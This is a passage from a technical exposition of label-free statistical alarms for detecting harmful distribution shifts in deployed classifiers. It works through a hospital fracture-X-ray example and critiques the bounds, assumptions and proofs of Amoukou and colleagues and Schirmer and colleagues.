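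The hypotheses change accordingly:

H_0: Q̄_t ≤ Q_0 + ε_tol for every t ≥ 1

H_1: Q̄_t > Q_0 + ε_tol for at least one t ≥ 1

The tolerance now applies to the frequency of high losses and is measured in percentage points. Amoukou and colleagues call the method a quantile detector because they set τ at a quantile of the losses on the calibration set.

This version doesn't need the assumption that the loss is bounded, because every term in the derivation is a probability and so lies between 0 and 1. The bound therefore also works for the logarithmic loss, which the labelled alarm cannot handle. The drawback is that Q̄_t doesn't depend on how far a loss exceeds τ. If τ is an error of 50,000 dollars in a house price, the monitor treats errors of 60,000 and 600,000 dollars the same way.

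### From high losses to the expected loss

Schirmer and colleagues wanted a bound on the risk itself, and they get it from Markov's inequality. A loss that is never negative is worth more than τ when it is high and at least 0 when it is low. Its expected value is therefore at least τ times the probability that it is high:

E[z] ≥ τ · P(z > τ)

Combining this with the previous bound gives their Proposition 1. For a loss between 0 and some maximum M, a loss threshold τ between 0 and M, and proxy values that satisfy their assumption,

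R̄_t ≥ τ (F̄_t − PFP_0) for every t ≥ 1

B_t denotes the right-hand side. The proposition also allows a different proxy threshold λ_k at each step, which matters for models that adapt. For a fixed model, one λ is enough.

With 0-1 loss, the expected loss is exactly the probability of an error, so the derivation doesn't require Markov's inequality or the factor τ. The result is again R̄_t ≥ F̄_t − PFP_0. Schirmer and colleagues state this as a separate corollary because classification error is the most common measure for adapting models.

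For other losses, the factor τ makes the bound much weaker. Suppose the hospital monitors the fracture classifier's Brier loss. With two classes, this loss is (1 − q)², where q is the probability the classifier gave the correct class. The loss exceeds 0.25 exactly when q is below one half, that is, when the classifier picks the wrong class. With τ = 0.25, the four groups of X-rays are therefore the same as in the table.

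Let the average Brier loss be 0.55 for misread X-rays and 0.05 for the rest. The source risk is then

0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.10

With the same tolerance of 0.05, the alarm goes off only when B_t > 0.15. That requires 0.25(F̄_t − 0.05) > 0.15, or a flagged rate above 65 percent, compared with 20 percent when the monitored risk was the error rate.

If the two average losses stay the same with the portable machine, the model's risk is 0.32 × 0.55 + 0.68 × 0.05 = 0.21, twice the source risk. But B_t is only 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which is lower than the risk before the shift, so the alarm will not fire however long the hospital waits.

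The monitor loses power because Markov's inequality counts every high loss as τ and every low loss as zero. Even on the source distribution, where the risk is 0.10, the lower bound is only 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025.

B_t also cannot exceed τ, because the flagged rate cannot exceed 1. If the source risk plus the tolerance is τ or more, the condition B_t > R_0 + ε_tol cannot be met. In the example, a tolerance of 0.15 would disable the alarm. Even if the classifier misread every X-ray with full confidence, for a risk of 1, B_t would be no higher than 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24. A larger τ raises this limit, but fewer losses then count as high.

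### Changing the hypothesis to recover power

Schirmer and colleagues recover some of this power by applying Markov's inequality to the source risk as well. Instead of comparing B_t with R_0, they compare it with the smaller quantity B_0 = τQ_0. The alarm condition becomes τ(F̄_t − PFP_0) > τQ_0 + ε_tol. Dividing by τ gives

F̄_t − PFP_0 > Q_0 + ε_tol/τ

The test now concerns Q̄_t instead of the risk. Its null hypothesis is that Q̄_t ≤ Q_0 + ε_tol/τ at every step, which is Amoukou and colleagues' hypothesis with a tolerance of ε_tol/τ.

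In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 in Brier loss becomes 0.05/0.25, or 20 percentage points in the frequency of high losses. The alarm then requires a flagged rate above 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 percent, instead of 65 percent under the original hypothesis. The portable machine's rate of 30 percent is still too low. With a tolerance of 0.01, which Schirmer and colleagues use for Brier loss, the required rate is 49 percent under the original hypothesis and 19 percent under the new one, so the portable machine raises the alarm only under the new one.

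The improvement comes from replacing R_0 with τQ_0, which lowers the required flagged rate by R_0/τ − Q_0. This is 0.40 − 0.10, or 30 percentage points, at either tolerance, and Markov's inequality ensures that it is never negative. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to τ no longer scaling down the lower bound, but dividing both sides of an inequality by τ doesn't change when it holds.

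The new test can miss a large rise in risk, and it can also raise an alarm without one. Suppose a shift leaves the error rate at 10 percent but makes the classifier less certain of its correct answers, raising their average loss from 0.05 to 0.20. The risk rises from 0.10 to 0.235, an increase well above a tolerance of 0.05. But the frequency of high losses has not changed, so the null hypothesis is true and the test is designed not to raise an alarm.

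Now suppose that the classifier misreads 31 percent of X-rays, but with much less confidence, so that the average loss is 0.26 for a misread X-ray and 0.03 for the others. The risk is still about 0.10. But high losses are now 21 percentage points more frequent, so the null hypothesis is false, and an alarm would not violate the false-alarm guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the new test is harder to interpret, especially because τ is determined by the calibration data and not by the operator.

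### Adding the sampling error

So far, the flagged rate, the source false-flag rate and the source risk have been exact. In practice, the monitor estimates all three, and each estimate needs a margin. Let f_t be the observed share of flagged inputs in the stream and a the observed share of false flags in the calibration set. The lower bound on the risk is then

L_t = τ (f_t − w_t − a − w_a)

where w_t and w_a are the two margins, and the factor τ drops out for 0-1 loss. The alarm fires when L_t > U + ε_tol, where U is the upper bound on the source risk, as in the labelled alarm.

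Schirmer and colleagues bound w_t with the empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence from the labelled alarm, applied to flags instead of losses. Hoeffding's inequality is enough for the two source quantities, provided the operator did not choose the thresholds on the same examples.

Each bound may fail with a small probability. Let these probabilities be α_1 for the flagged rate, α_2 for the source false-flag rate and α_source for the source risk. If none of the bounds fails, the assumption about false flags holds and the null hypothesis is true, then at every step

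L_t ≤ B_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R_0 + ε_tol ≤ U + ε_tol

and the alarm cannot fire. By the union bound, the false-alarm probability is therefore at most α_1 + α_2 + α_source. Schirmer and colleagues write α_test for α_1 + α_2, so the guarantee looks the same as with labels. The difference is that it now also depends on the assumption.

The fracture classifier has 1,000 calibration examples. With α_2 = α_source = 0.025, Hoeffding's margin is again 0.043 for each source quantity. For the error rate, the alarm then needs

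0.10 + 0.043 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.043 = 0.286

or a flagged rate of about 28.6 percent instead of 20, plus the stream's own margin w_t. Schirmer and colleagues allow a total false-alarm probability of 0.2, which leaves α_1 = 0.15 for the stream. With the closed formula of Howard and colleagues, this gives:

| X-rays since deployment | Margin w_t (points) | Observed flagged rate needed |
|---|---|---|
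| 1,000 | 5.8 | 34.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 30.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 29.2% |

If the hospital uses the portable machine from the first day and the monitor flags 30 percent of its X-rays, the alarm fires after about 17,800 X-rays. At 40 percent, it fires after about 240. By the same formula, an alarm with labels would detect the portable machine's error rate of 32 percent after about 190 X-rays. The label-free alarm is much slower at 30 percent because that rate is only 1.4 points above the line, and the number of X-rays needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that distance.

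The delay also depends on the shape of the margin. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, derive an approximate delay for a simpler confidence sequence, whose boundary is a straight line. They derive it for labelled losses, but it applies equally to flags. If the true flagged rate is above the line by Δ from the start, the alarm fires after about

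t = log(1/α_1) / (sΔ − ψ(s)v)

inputs, where v is the variance of a single flag (1 if flagged, 0 if not) and ψ(s) = −log(1 − s) − s. The operator has to choose the number s, between 0 and 1, before monitoring begins. For a flagged rate of 30 percent, Δ is 0.014 and v is 0.21. The best choice is s = 0.063, which gives about 4,200 X-rays instead of 17,800. But if the operator expects a flagged rate of 40 percent and picks the best value for that, about 0.32, the margin never shrinks below about 4 points. A flagged rate of 30 percent would then never trigger the alarm. Howard and colleagues' curved boundaries are slower in the best case but shrink towards zero, so they eventually detect any rate above the line.

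For Brier loss, the source margin raises the required flagged rate more, because the alarm condition divides both the margin and the source risk by τ. With a tolerance of 0.01, the required rate under the original hypothesis rises from 49 to 71 percent, before adding w_t. Under the changed hypothesis it rises only from 19 to 28 percent, so the portable machine still triggers the alarm.

Amoukou et al. and Schirmer et al. both bound the two source quantities separately. For 0-1 loss, this is looser than necessary, because the alarm uses only their sum, R_0 + PFP_0, the probability that a source X-ray is misread, flagged or both. The hospital can estimate this probability, 15 percent in the example, with a single count. One Hoeffding bound with the combined error probability of 0.05 has a margin of 0.039, whereas the two separate bounds have margins of 0.043 each. This lowers the line from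 28.6 to 23.9 percent, so the portable machine triggers the alarm after about 880 X-rays instead of 17,800. The false-alarm guarantee does not change.

### Two alarms for high losses

Amoukou and colleagues propose two alarms. The stricter one tests the hypothesis that Q̄_t never exceeds Q_0 + ε_tol. It fires when the lower bound on Q̄_t exceeds an upper bound on Q_0 plus the tolerance. By their Theorem 4.2, its false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities, provided the stream's false-flag rate does not exceed the source rate.

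The theorem is correct, but the proof in the paper's appendix wrongly compares the lower bound with the flagged rate on the stream and the upper bound with the flagged rate on the source data. The proof then works only if the flagged rate rises by at most ε_tol whenever the null hypothesis is true, which the null hypothesis does not guarantee. In the fracture example, the error rate could rise from 10 to 15 percent, the most that the tolerance of 5 points allows. If the monitor flagged every error on the stream, plus another 5 percent of inputs that the model got right, the flagged rate would rise by 8 points, from 12 to 20 percent.

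The argument works with the probability of a high loss instead. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and both bounds hold, with L_t now the lower bound on Q̄_t and U the upper bound on Q_0. Then

L_t ≤ Q̄_t ≤ Q_0 + ε_tol ≤ U + ε_tol

at every step, and the alarm cannot fire. Here too, a false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to fail.

The stricter alarm has low power because it compares unlike quantities. Its lower bound for the stream leaves out the misses, but Q_0 includes them. The high losses on the source distribution are the flagged ones and the misses. Adding the false flags gives all flagged inputs plus the misses, so Q_0 + PFP_0 = F_0 + PFN_0, where F_0 is the source flagged rate. The alarm condition F̄_t − PFP_0 > Q_0 + ε_tol is therefore the same as

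F̄_t > F_0 + PFN_0 + ε_tol

The flagged rate has to rise by the tolerance plus the source miss rate. In the example, it has to rise to 12 + 3 + 5 = 20 percent, as before.

Amoukou and colleagues' second, more sensitive alarm leaves the misses out on both sides. It replaces Q_0 with P_0(u_0 > λ, z_0 > τ), the source rate of flagged high losses, which is 7 percent in the example. The condition becomes

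F̄_t > F_0 + ε_tol

and the alarm fires at a flagged rate above 17 percent. Its guarantee covers a different hypothesis, that the average rate of *flagged* high losses has not risen by more than the tolerance. A shift can violate this hypothesis without making the classifier any worse.

| Per 100 X-rays | Flagged errors | False flags | Misses | Error rate | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
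| Source | 7 | 5 | 3 | 10% | 12% |
| Former misses flagged | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 15% |
| More errors, all flagged | 14 | 5 | 0 | 14% | 19% |

In the second row, the classifier makes as many errors as before, but its confidence is now low on all of them. Grainier images could cause this. With zero tolerance, the more sensitive alarm fires when the flagged rate exceeds 12 percent, so it fires here even though the error rate is unchanged. The stricter alarm requires a rate above 15 percent, so it does not fire. This matters because Amoukou and colleagues use the more sensitive alarm with zero tolerance in their main experiments.

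A tolerance of 5 points prevents that alarm, since former misses can add at most 3 points to the flagged rate. But in the third row, the flagged rate of 19 percent sets off the more sensitive alarm even though the error rate has risen by 4 points, which is within the tolerance. In general, the more sensitive alarm implies only that the error rate has risen by more than the tolerance minus the source miss rate, or 2 points in the example. To get the stricter alarm's guarantee, the operator would have to add the miss rate to the tolerance, which would make the two alarms identical. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the stricter alarm had a smaller share of false alarms but detected far fewer harmful shifts.

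The more sensitive alarm needs labels only to choose the thresholds. Its condition compares the flagged rate on the stream with the flagged rate on the source data, and the hospital can measure both without diagnoses. Amoukou and colleagues still use labelled data to estimate the false flags and the flagged high losses separately. With the margins of the fracture example, this raises the line from 17 to 25.6 percent. If the hospital instead had 100,000 unlabelled source X-rays, it could estimate their flagged rate directly, and a single Hoeffding bound at 0.05 would put the line at 17.4 percent. Such a monitor detects any rise in the flagged rate beyond the tolerance, but only the assumption about false flags connects that rise to the classifier's errors.

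## The assumption on which the guarantee rests

The label-free alarm responds to the flagged rate, but its guarantee is about the error rate. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about false flags on the test stream, and checking that assumption on the stream requires labels.

### A stricter and a weaker version

Amoukou and colleagues assume that the false-flag rate, averaged over all steps since deployment began, never exceeds its source value:

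avg PFP_k ≤ PFP_0 for every t ≥ 1

The fracture classifier's source rate is 5 percent, so the hospital has to assume that false flags never make up more than 5 percent of the stream so far.

Schirmer and colleagues let the average false-flag rate exceed the source value by as much as the average miss rate:

avg PFP_k ≤ PFP_0 + avg PFN_k for every t ≥ 1

Any stream that satisfies the stricter version also satisfies the weaker one, because the miss rate cannot be negative. If nothing has changed since the calibration data, the stricter version holds with equality, so any rise in false flags violates it. The weaker version then has a margin of 3 percentage points, equal to the source miss rate.

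The inequalities have the same form for losses that take more than two values, where τ separates low losses from high ones. Both versions concern averages since deployment began, so a brief burst of false flags late in a long deployment might not violate either one.

### Three streams

Suppose a sports clinic starts sending its patients to the hospital. Many of their X-rays show a faint dark line across the bone. The classifier labels these X-rays normal, but with low confidence, and the flagged rate rises to 40 percent. The line could be a fresh crack, which counts as a fracture, or the trace of a healed one. The classifier is usually wrong about these X-rays if most of the lines are fresh cracks, and usually right if most are healed.

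In a third case, the clinic sends nobody and the X-rays look the same as before deployment. But the hospital's radiologists have started to count hairline cracks as fractures, and the classifier predicts with high confidence that X-rays with such cracks are normal.

| Per 100 X-rays | Flagged errors | False flags | Misses | Error rate | Flagged rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 7 | 5 | 3 | 10% | 12% | 7% |
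| Fresh cracks | 33 | 7 | 6 | 39% | 40% | 35% |
| Healed cracks | 11 | 29 | 2 | 13% | 40% | 35% |
| New definition | 9 | 3 | 26 | 35% | 12% | 7% |

The lower bound is the flagged rate minus the source false-flag rate of 5 percent. As before, the hospital accepts an error rate of up to 15 percent, so if sampling error is ignored, the alarm fires when the flagged rate exceeds 20 percent.

With fresh cracks, the alarm correctly fires. False flags have risen from 5 to 7 percent, which violates the stricter assumption, but the weaker assumption holds because 7 is less than 5 + 6. The bound of 35 percent is still below the true error rate of 39 percent.

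With healed cracks, the error rate of 13 percent is within the tolerance, so any alarm is false. But the flagged rate is again 40 percent, and the alarm fires after about 240 X-rays, even with the sampling margins for 1,000 calibration examples. The hospital capped the false-alarm probability at 0.2, but here it is practically 1. The weaker assumption fails because 29 is far more than 5 + 2.

Under the new definition, the error rate has more than tripled, but the flagged rate is the same as on the source data, so the alarm does not go off. Both assumptions hold, since false flags have fallen to 3 percent. The lower bound of 7 percent is correct but useless. The guarantee still holds because it limits only false alarms, and neither assumption prevents the monitor from missing a harmful shift.

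### The assumption and the bound are the same statement

The healed cracks break the weaker assumption and also make the bound invalid. For 0-1 loss, these always happen together. The error rate satisfies the identity

R̄_t = F̄_t − avg PFP_k + avg PFN_k

and the bound states that

R̄_t ≥ F̄_t − PFP_0

Substituting the identity into the bound and cancelling F̄_t on both sides leaves

avg PFN_k − avg PFP_k ≥ −PFP_0

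which is the weaker assumption with its terms in a different order. Each step also works in reverse. Schirmer and colleagues derive the bound from the assumption, but one could just as well derive the assumption from the bound.

It follows that no weaker assumption could support this bound, and that assuming the inequality amounts to assuming that the bound is valid. The theorem about false alarms therefore guarantees that if the bound is valid for the true rates, sampling error will seldom cause a false alarm, however often the operator looks. This is weaker than the guarantee for the labelled alarm, where the confidence sequence covers everything the hospital doesn't know about the running risk. Without labels, the confidence sequence covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of X-rays, and the assumption has to cover the uncertainty from having no diagnoses. The false-alarm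 probability is guaranteed to be at most 0.2 only for shifts that keep the bound valid.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the shift as well as on the proxy. The streams of fresh and healed cracks can produce exactly the same proxy values, yet the assumption holds for one and fails for the other. It is therefore misleading to introduce the assumption, as Schirmer and colleagues do, as a formal statement of how informative the proxy is.

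An uninformative proxy can also satisfy the assumption. Suppose the monitor flags 12 percent of all X-rays at random. On the source data, 90 percent of these flags are false, so PFP_0 is 10.8 percent and the lower bound is always 12 − 10.8 = 1.2 percent. By the equivalence, the assumption holds on every stream with an error rate of at least 1.2 percent. A monitor that never flags anything satisfies the assumption on every stream. Misses make the assumption easier to satisfy, because they appear on the larger side of the inequality.

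The more sensitive alarm of Amoukou and colleagues tracks only the flagged high losses, whose average rate is F̄_t − avg PFP_k. This rate is at least F̄_t − PFP_0 exactly when the average false-flag rate does not exceed PFP_0, which is the stricter assumption. With fresh cracks, the bound is 35 percent but flagged errors make up only 33 percent of the stream, so the bound fails for flagged errors even though it holds for the error rate. The weaker assumption therefore cannot replace the stricter one for this alarm.

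For the error rate, a violation of the stricter assumption does not show that the bound is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues draw that conclusion in an experiment with increasingly noisy ImageNet photographs, where the stricter assumption fails for 0-1 loss. In the same experiment, they describe the bound of Amoukou and colleagues as extremely loose, meaning it lies far below the true error rate. Such a bound is valid but not very useful.

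### Losses with more than two values

For other losses, the same algebra applies to the probability of a high loss, Q̄_t. The weaker assumption holds exactly when Q̄_t ≥ F̄_t − PFP_0. Multiplying the right-hand side by τ gives the bound on the expected loss. Because Markov's inequality adds some slack, the assumption is sufficient for that bound but not necessary.

To see how much slack there is, let V be the amount by which the weaker assumption fails:

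V = avg PFP_k − PFP_0 − avg PFN_k

The bound on the expected loss is then τ(Q̄_t + V), and it remains valid as long as

τV ≤ R̄_t − τQ̄_t

The right-hand side is the slack from Markov's inequality.

Suppose the loss is the Brier loss with τ = 0.25, and its average is again 0.55 for a misread X-ray and 0.05 for the others. With healed cracks, the risk is 0.13 × 0.55 + 0.87 × 0.05 = 0.115. The bound is 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, which is below the risk, so it is valid even though the assumption fails by 22 points. The bound is also below the limit of 0.15, so the alarm does not go off.

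The changed hypothesis removes that slack from the comparison, so this protection disappears. The same tolerance then allows high losses to rise to 30 percent of X-rays, and the alarm fires when the flagged rate exceeds 35 percent. With healed cracks, high losses have risen only to 13 percent, but the flagged rate is 40 percent, so the alarm fires falsely. The changed hypothesis makes the alarm more sensitive but also more dependent on the assumption.

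### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

X-rays of fresh and healed cracks can have the same distribution. The classifier then makes the same predictions with the same confidence, and the monitor flags the same images. The two cases differ only in their diagnoses, which the hospital doesn't have.

Any other label-free monitor has the same limitation. An error estimator, an ensemble of further classifiers and a direct comparison of old and new images all use only the inputs and models trained earlier. Their outputs therefore have the same distribution in both streams. A monitor that detects the fresh cracks with 95 percent probability also raises a false alarm for the healed ones with the same probability. Collecting more X-rays does not help, because the two streams have the same X-rays.

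The argument extends to every harmful shift. Suppose that a label-free alarm for a fixed classifier had a false-alarm probability of at most α under all possible shifts, with no assumption about false flags. For any stream, however high its error rate, there is a possible second stream with the same inputs in which every prediction is correct. The error rate on the second stream is zero, so the alarm may fire there with probability at most α. Because the alarm uses no labels and the inputs are the same, it also fires on the first stream with probability at most α. The hospital could do equally well by ignoring the X-rays and raising an alarm at random with probability α.

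Every useful label-free alarm therefore depends on an assumption that rules out some shifts. The assumption about false flags rules out healed cracks, along with the hypothetical streams in which the classifier is always right while the flagged rate is well above 5 percent.

Garg and colleagues prove a related result about estimating accuracy. Someone who knows the whole source distribution and the whole distribution of the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this information, together with the assumptions about the shift, also determines the probabilities of the labels given the inputs. Otherwise, two different sets of label probabilities are possible, and some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. Estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is thus as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

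For one particular classifier, the requirement is a little weaker because the hospital needs only the average probability of an error. Changes that cancel out across X-rays therefore don't matter. With more than two classes, it also doesn't matter which other class is the true one when the classifier is wrong. But the streams with fresh and healed cracks have average error rates of 39 and 13 percent, so the inputs do not determine even this average.

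Garg and colleagues also show that narrowing down the type of shift may not be enough to determine the error rate. In their example, the new inputs form the same two clusters as the source inputs but in different proportions. The error rate depends on whether the distribution of labels given inputs or the distribution of inputs given labels has stayed the same. Both explanations fit the new inputs perfectly, so any method that estimates the error rate correctly under one will get it wrong under the other.

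In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to classifiers that output a set of candidate labels, which must contain the correct label with a chosen probability in every class. They construct two possible label distributions for the same inputs. In one group of inputs, a certain class occurs equally often under both distributions, but in another group it occurs under only one. A rule without labels has to include that class often enough in the second group in case it occurs there, and if it doesn't, the sets are needlessly large. Han and colleagues prove that this problem remains even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and with rules that use randomness.

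This result has the same form as the one for alarms. A rule can avoid errors by always outputting every label, just as a monitor can avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm. Without labels or assumptions, a method can have such a guarantee only by giving up much of its usefulness.

### Shifts that stay invisible

The new definition of a fracture is an extreme case, because only the relation between X-rays and labels has changed. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, point out that no monitor without labels can identify this kind of shift. The X-rays are distributed as before, so a fixed classifier's proxy values are too, even if its error rate rises from 10 percent to 35 or 90.

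Cobb and Van Looveren nevertheless think it reasonable to look for shifts in the inputs unless there is a reason to expect the inputs to stay the same. Many changes affect both the inputs and the model's errors. A damaged X-ray machine produces different images and more errors, and a new group of patients may have different bones and different injuries. A monitor may detect such changes. But fresh and healed cracks change the inputs by the same amount, so detecting a change doesn't show whether it is harmful.

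The flagged rate can also stay the same when the inputs visibly change. If a new machine produces images that the classifier misreads with high confidence, the rate may stay at 12 percent even though a radiologist would immediately see the difference. A monitor that compares the images directly could detect this shift, but it could not measure how many images the classifier misreads.

Some assumptions make it possible to work out the new error rate from the inputs. The best known are that the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same, or that the distribution of inputs given labels does. A later section covers methods that use them. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) studies a more general assumption called sparse joint shift. It allows the label and a limited number of input features to change together, as long as the remaining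 features keep the same distribution given the label and the features that changed. In the hospital example, the share of fractures and the patients' ages could both change, but fractured wrists at age 70 would have to look the same as before.

The remaining features can then determine how the labels and the shifted features have changed, provided that different combinations of label and shifted features produce linearly independent patterns in the remaining features. Without linear independence, some shifts cannot be identified, no matter how few features change. If every feature may change, the assumption no longer restricts anything and the problem is again unsolvable.

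The assumption about false flags is more modest, since it implies only that the error rate is no lower than the bound. The hospital can use it without naming the features that changed, but it is harder to relate to anything the hospital knows about its patients or machines.

### How large the violations are

Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption holds exactly, but they expect violations to be small in realistic settings. They argue that false flags are rare on the source distribution when the thresholds are well chosen, and that a substantial increase in false flags would require a shift aimed specifically at the rare inputs that have a low loss but a high proxy value.

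The other reason is an empirical check. On streams for which they had the labels, they measured

δ = avg PFP_k − PFP_0

at the end of each stream. They did this for their artificial tabular shifts and for the census data. In both groups, the assumption held about half the time. Where it failed, δ was very small, often less than 0.01, or one false flag per 100 inputs.

The argument about rare inputs does not cover a simpler way for false flags to increase. A shift can bring more flagged inputs without changing the share of them that the model gets right. Suppose that the hospital starts to see more X-rays of the difficult kinds it has always seen. The classifier still misreads 7 in 12 of the flagged X-rays and 3 in 88 of the others. When the flagged rate reaches 20 percent, the false-flag rate has risen from 5 to 8.3 percent, so the stricter assumption fails. The miss rate is 2.7 percent,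 so the weaker assumption narrowly fails too, and the bound of 15 percent exceeds the true error rate of 14.4 percent.

If the flagged rate reaches 40 percent in the same way, false flags make up 16.7 percent of X-rays, the bound is 35 percent, and the true error rate is about 25 percent. The stricter assumption requires flags to become more reliable as they become more common. It would hold here only if the classifier misread at least 35 of every 40 flagged X-rays, or 88 percent, compared with 58 percent on the source data.

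Amoukou and colleagues' data suggest that they usually don't. Their thresholds keep the share of false flags among all flags below 20 percent on the calibration data. After the artificial shifts, this share was similar, almost always below 25 percent, though it sometimes reached 40. Amoukou and colleagues call this stability promising, and it is promising for the usefulness of the flags. But if the share stays at 20 percent while the flagged rate rises by 5 points, the false-flag rate rises by 1 point, so δ is 0.01. If the flagged rate rises by 30 points, δ is 0.06. The small violations may partly reflect modest rises in the flagged rate, and larger shifts could produce larger violations.

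The finding that the assumption held half the time is also not very informative, because sampling error alone could produce it. If the false-flag rate did not change, the true δ would be zero, and the measured value would be negative about as often as positive. With 1,000 calibration examples and a source rate of 0.05, the measured source rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.007. Measured violations below 0.01 are therefore hard to distinguish from no violation on a data set of that size.

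Averaging over the whole stream also makes δ smaller. In the census experiment, the shift begins only at step 3,300. If the false-flag rate rose by 4 points and half of the stream came after the change, δ would be only 2 points at the end. In a longer deployment, it would approach 4. The assumption also has to hold at every step, and a measurement at the end of a stream doesn't show whether it held earlier.

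### When a violation causes a false alarm

A violation of the weaker assumption makes the bound invalid, but it does not always cause a false alarm. For 0-1 loss, the bound equals R̄_t + V, so if we ignore sampling error, a false alarm requires V to exceed the gap between the actual error rate and the limit. If the hospital's error rate is still 10 percent and the limit is 15 percent, a violation of up to 5 percentage points will not cause a false alarm.

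A violation also causes no false alarm if the shift is harmful anyway. This is usually the case when the hospital simply sees more difficult X-rays. The alarm fires when the flagged rate exceeds 20 percent, and the error rate exceeds its limit of 15 percent once the flagged rate reaches about 21 percent, so the alarm is false only in the narrow range between them. A higher tolerance widens this range because V keeps growing with the flagged rate. With a tolerance of 15 points instead of 5, the alarm is false for flagged rates between 30 and 39 percent.

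Schirmer and colleagues found a real example in which a violation of the assumption did not cause a false alarm. For a fixed classifier of ImageNet photographs under the heaviest level of noise, even the weaker assumption failed throughout the test stream. But the error rate had risen by more than the tolerance, so an alarm was appropriate. The weaker assumption held better for models that adapt during deployment.

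The sampling margins provide some unintended protection. With 1,000 calibration examples, the margins for the two source quantities add up to 8.6 points. The true sampling errors are usually much smaller, so the rest of the margin can absorb a small violation of the assumption. This spare margin is the main protection for the sensitive alarm with zero tolerance. Suppose the rate of flagged errors stays at 7 percent and false flags rise from 5 to 6 percent. The total flagged rate is then 13 percent, which is above the source rate of 12 percent but well below the 20.6 percent at which the alarm fires with the source margins included.

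With 100,000 calibration examples, the two margins total only 0.86 points. The alarm then fires at about 12.9 percent, so the same violation of 1 point would eventually cause a false alarm. A larger calibration set makes the monitor more sensitive both to harmful shifts and to violations of its assumption. Whether a violation matters depends on how far it moves the bound towards the point at which the alarm fires. Amoukou and colleagues instead consider the violations negligible next to their maximum false-alarm threshold of 0.2, a comparison that is of little help.

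### Correcting for a known margin

If the hospital knew how large δ could become, it could restore the guarantee. Suppose that the average false-flag rate never exceeds PFP_0 + δ. Subtracting δ from the lower bound gives

L_t^corr = L_t − δ

and the alarm fires when L_t^corr > U + ε_tol. The proof is the same as before, with PFP_0 + δ in place of PFP_0. Amoukou and colleagues' appendix describes the correction in words as adding δ to the lower bound, but its formula correctly subtracts it.

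The correction adds δ to the flagged rate needed to trigger the alarm. With fresh cracks, δ is 7 − 5 = 2 points, so the required rate rises from 20 to 22 percent, and the flagged rate of 40 percent still triggers the alarm. With healed cracks, δ is 29 − 5 = 24 points, so the required rate rises to 44 percent and the false alarm no longer occurs.

But the hospital doesn't know which of these streams it has. Estimating δ requires counting the flagged X-rays that the classifier read correctly, which requires diagnoses. Because the X-rays are the same in both streams, any method that estimates δ without labels gives the same estimate for both, although the true values are 2 and 24 points. A correction of 20 points or more prevents both the false alarm for healed cracks and the correct alarm for fresh ones.

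Whenever the flagged rate exceeds PFP_0, the hospital could set δ = F̄_t − PFP_0. This value is always safe because false flags can never outnumber flags, but it makes the corrected bound zero, so the alarm never fires.

The hospital could instead choose δ from experience. It could add blur or noise to its labelled calibration X-rays and measure how much the false-flag rate rises, or measure the rise in past shifts for which the diagnoses have since arrived. Either method replaces the assumption about false flags with the assumption that the next shift will be no worse than those the hospital has tried or seen. The hospital may find this assumption easier to defend to a radiologist, but it cannot confirm it from the X-rays alone.

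Zhang and colleagues object that the assumptions behind label-free monitors are "difficult to validate". They wrongly describe these as assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, since neither version requires calibrated probabilities. The objection is still sound and, if anything, too mild, because it is impossible to validate the assumption for an arbitrary shift without labels. Zhang and colleagues avoid the assumption by using a few labels from the test stream. Schirmer and colleagues accept that checking it takes a labelled stream, and hope for diagnostics that could detect possible violations without one. Such a diagnostic could warn that the X-rays look unusual, but it would give the same warning whether the cracks were fresh or healed.

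Amoukou and colleagues measured shifts whose labels were available, so their results do not answer this objection. The results are evidence that moderate shifts in tabular data seldom raise the false-flag rate by much. A hospital with similar data and modest changes in its flagged rate has some reason to rely on the alarm. When the flagged rate more than triples, as it does with the sports clinic's patients, the hospital can infer little from those results about how many of the new flags are false. It would need to diagnose some of the flagged X-rays to find out.

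## Setting the thresholds from labelled source data

The hospital decides what counts as a flag, even though it cannot check the assumption about false flags on its new X-rays. The calibration set includes diagnoses, so the hospital can try any pair of thresholds on it and count the false flags and misses.

### What moving the thresholds does

The table shows five proxy thresholds for the fracture classifier, applied to 1,000 calibration X-rays. The classifier misreads 100 of them. The row for λ = 0.20 has the same proportions as the earlier examples. The last column gives the lower bound on the error rate for the portable machine, ignoring sampling error. The true error rate for that machine is 32 percent.

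| λ | Flagged errors | False flags | Misses | False share of flags | F1 score | Bound, portable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 250 | 10 | 74% | 0.41 | 24.5% |
| 0.10 | 80 | 110 | 20 | 58% | 0.55 | 26.8% |
| 0.20 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 42% | 0.64 | 25.0% |
| 0.28 | 63 | 37 | 37 | 37% | 0.63 | 22.8% |
| 0.40 | 32 | 7 | 68 | 18% | 0.46 | 11.9% |

Raising λ reduces false flags but increases misses. No threshold eliminates both, because the scores of correct and incorrect predictions overlap, as Liu and colleagues found with 140 image classifiers.

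On the source data, the bound is below the error rate by exactly the miss rate, so the lowest threshold looks best. But with the portable machine, λ = 0.05 gives a looser bound than λ = 0.10. The classifier now reads fewer X-rays correctly, so false flags fall to 19 percent, while the bound still subtracts the source rate of 25 percent. At λ = 0.40, the bound is loose because the monitor misses most of the errors.

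Tightening the bound also makes it easier to break, because the gap between the bound and the true error rate is how much further false flags could rise before the weaker assumption fails. If nothing has shifted, they could rise by 2 points at λ = 0.10 and by 6.8 points at λ = 0.40.

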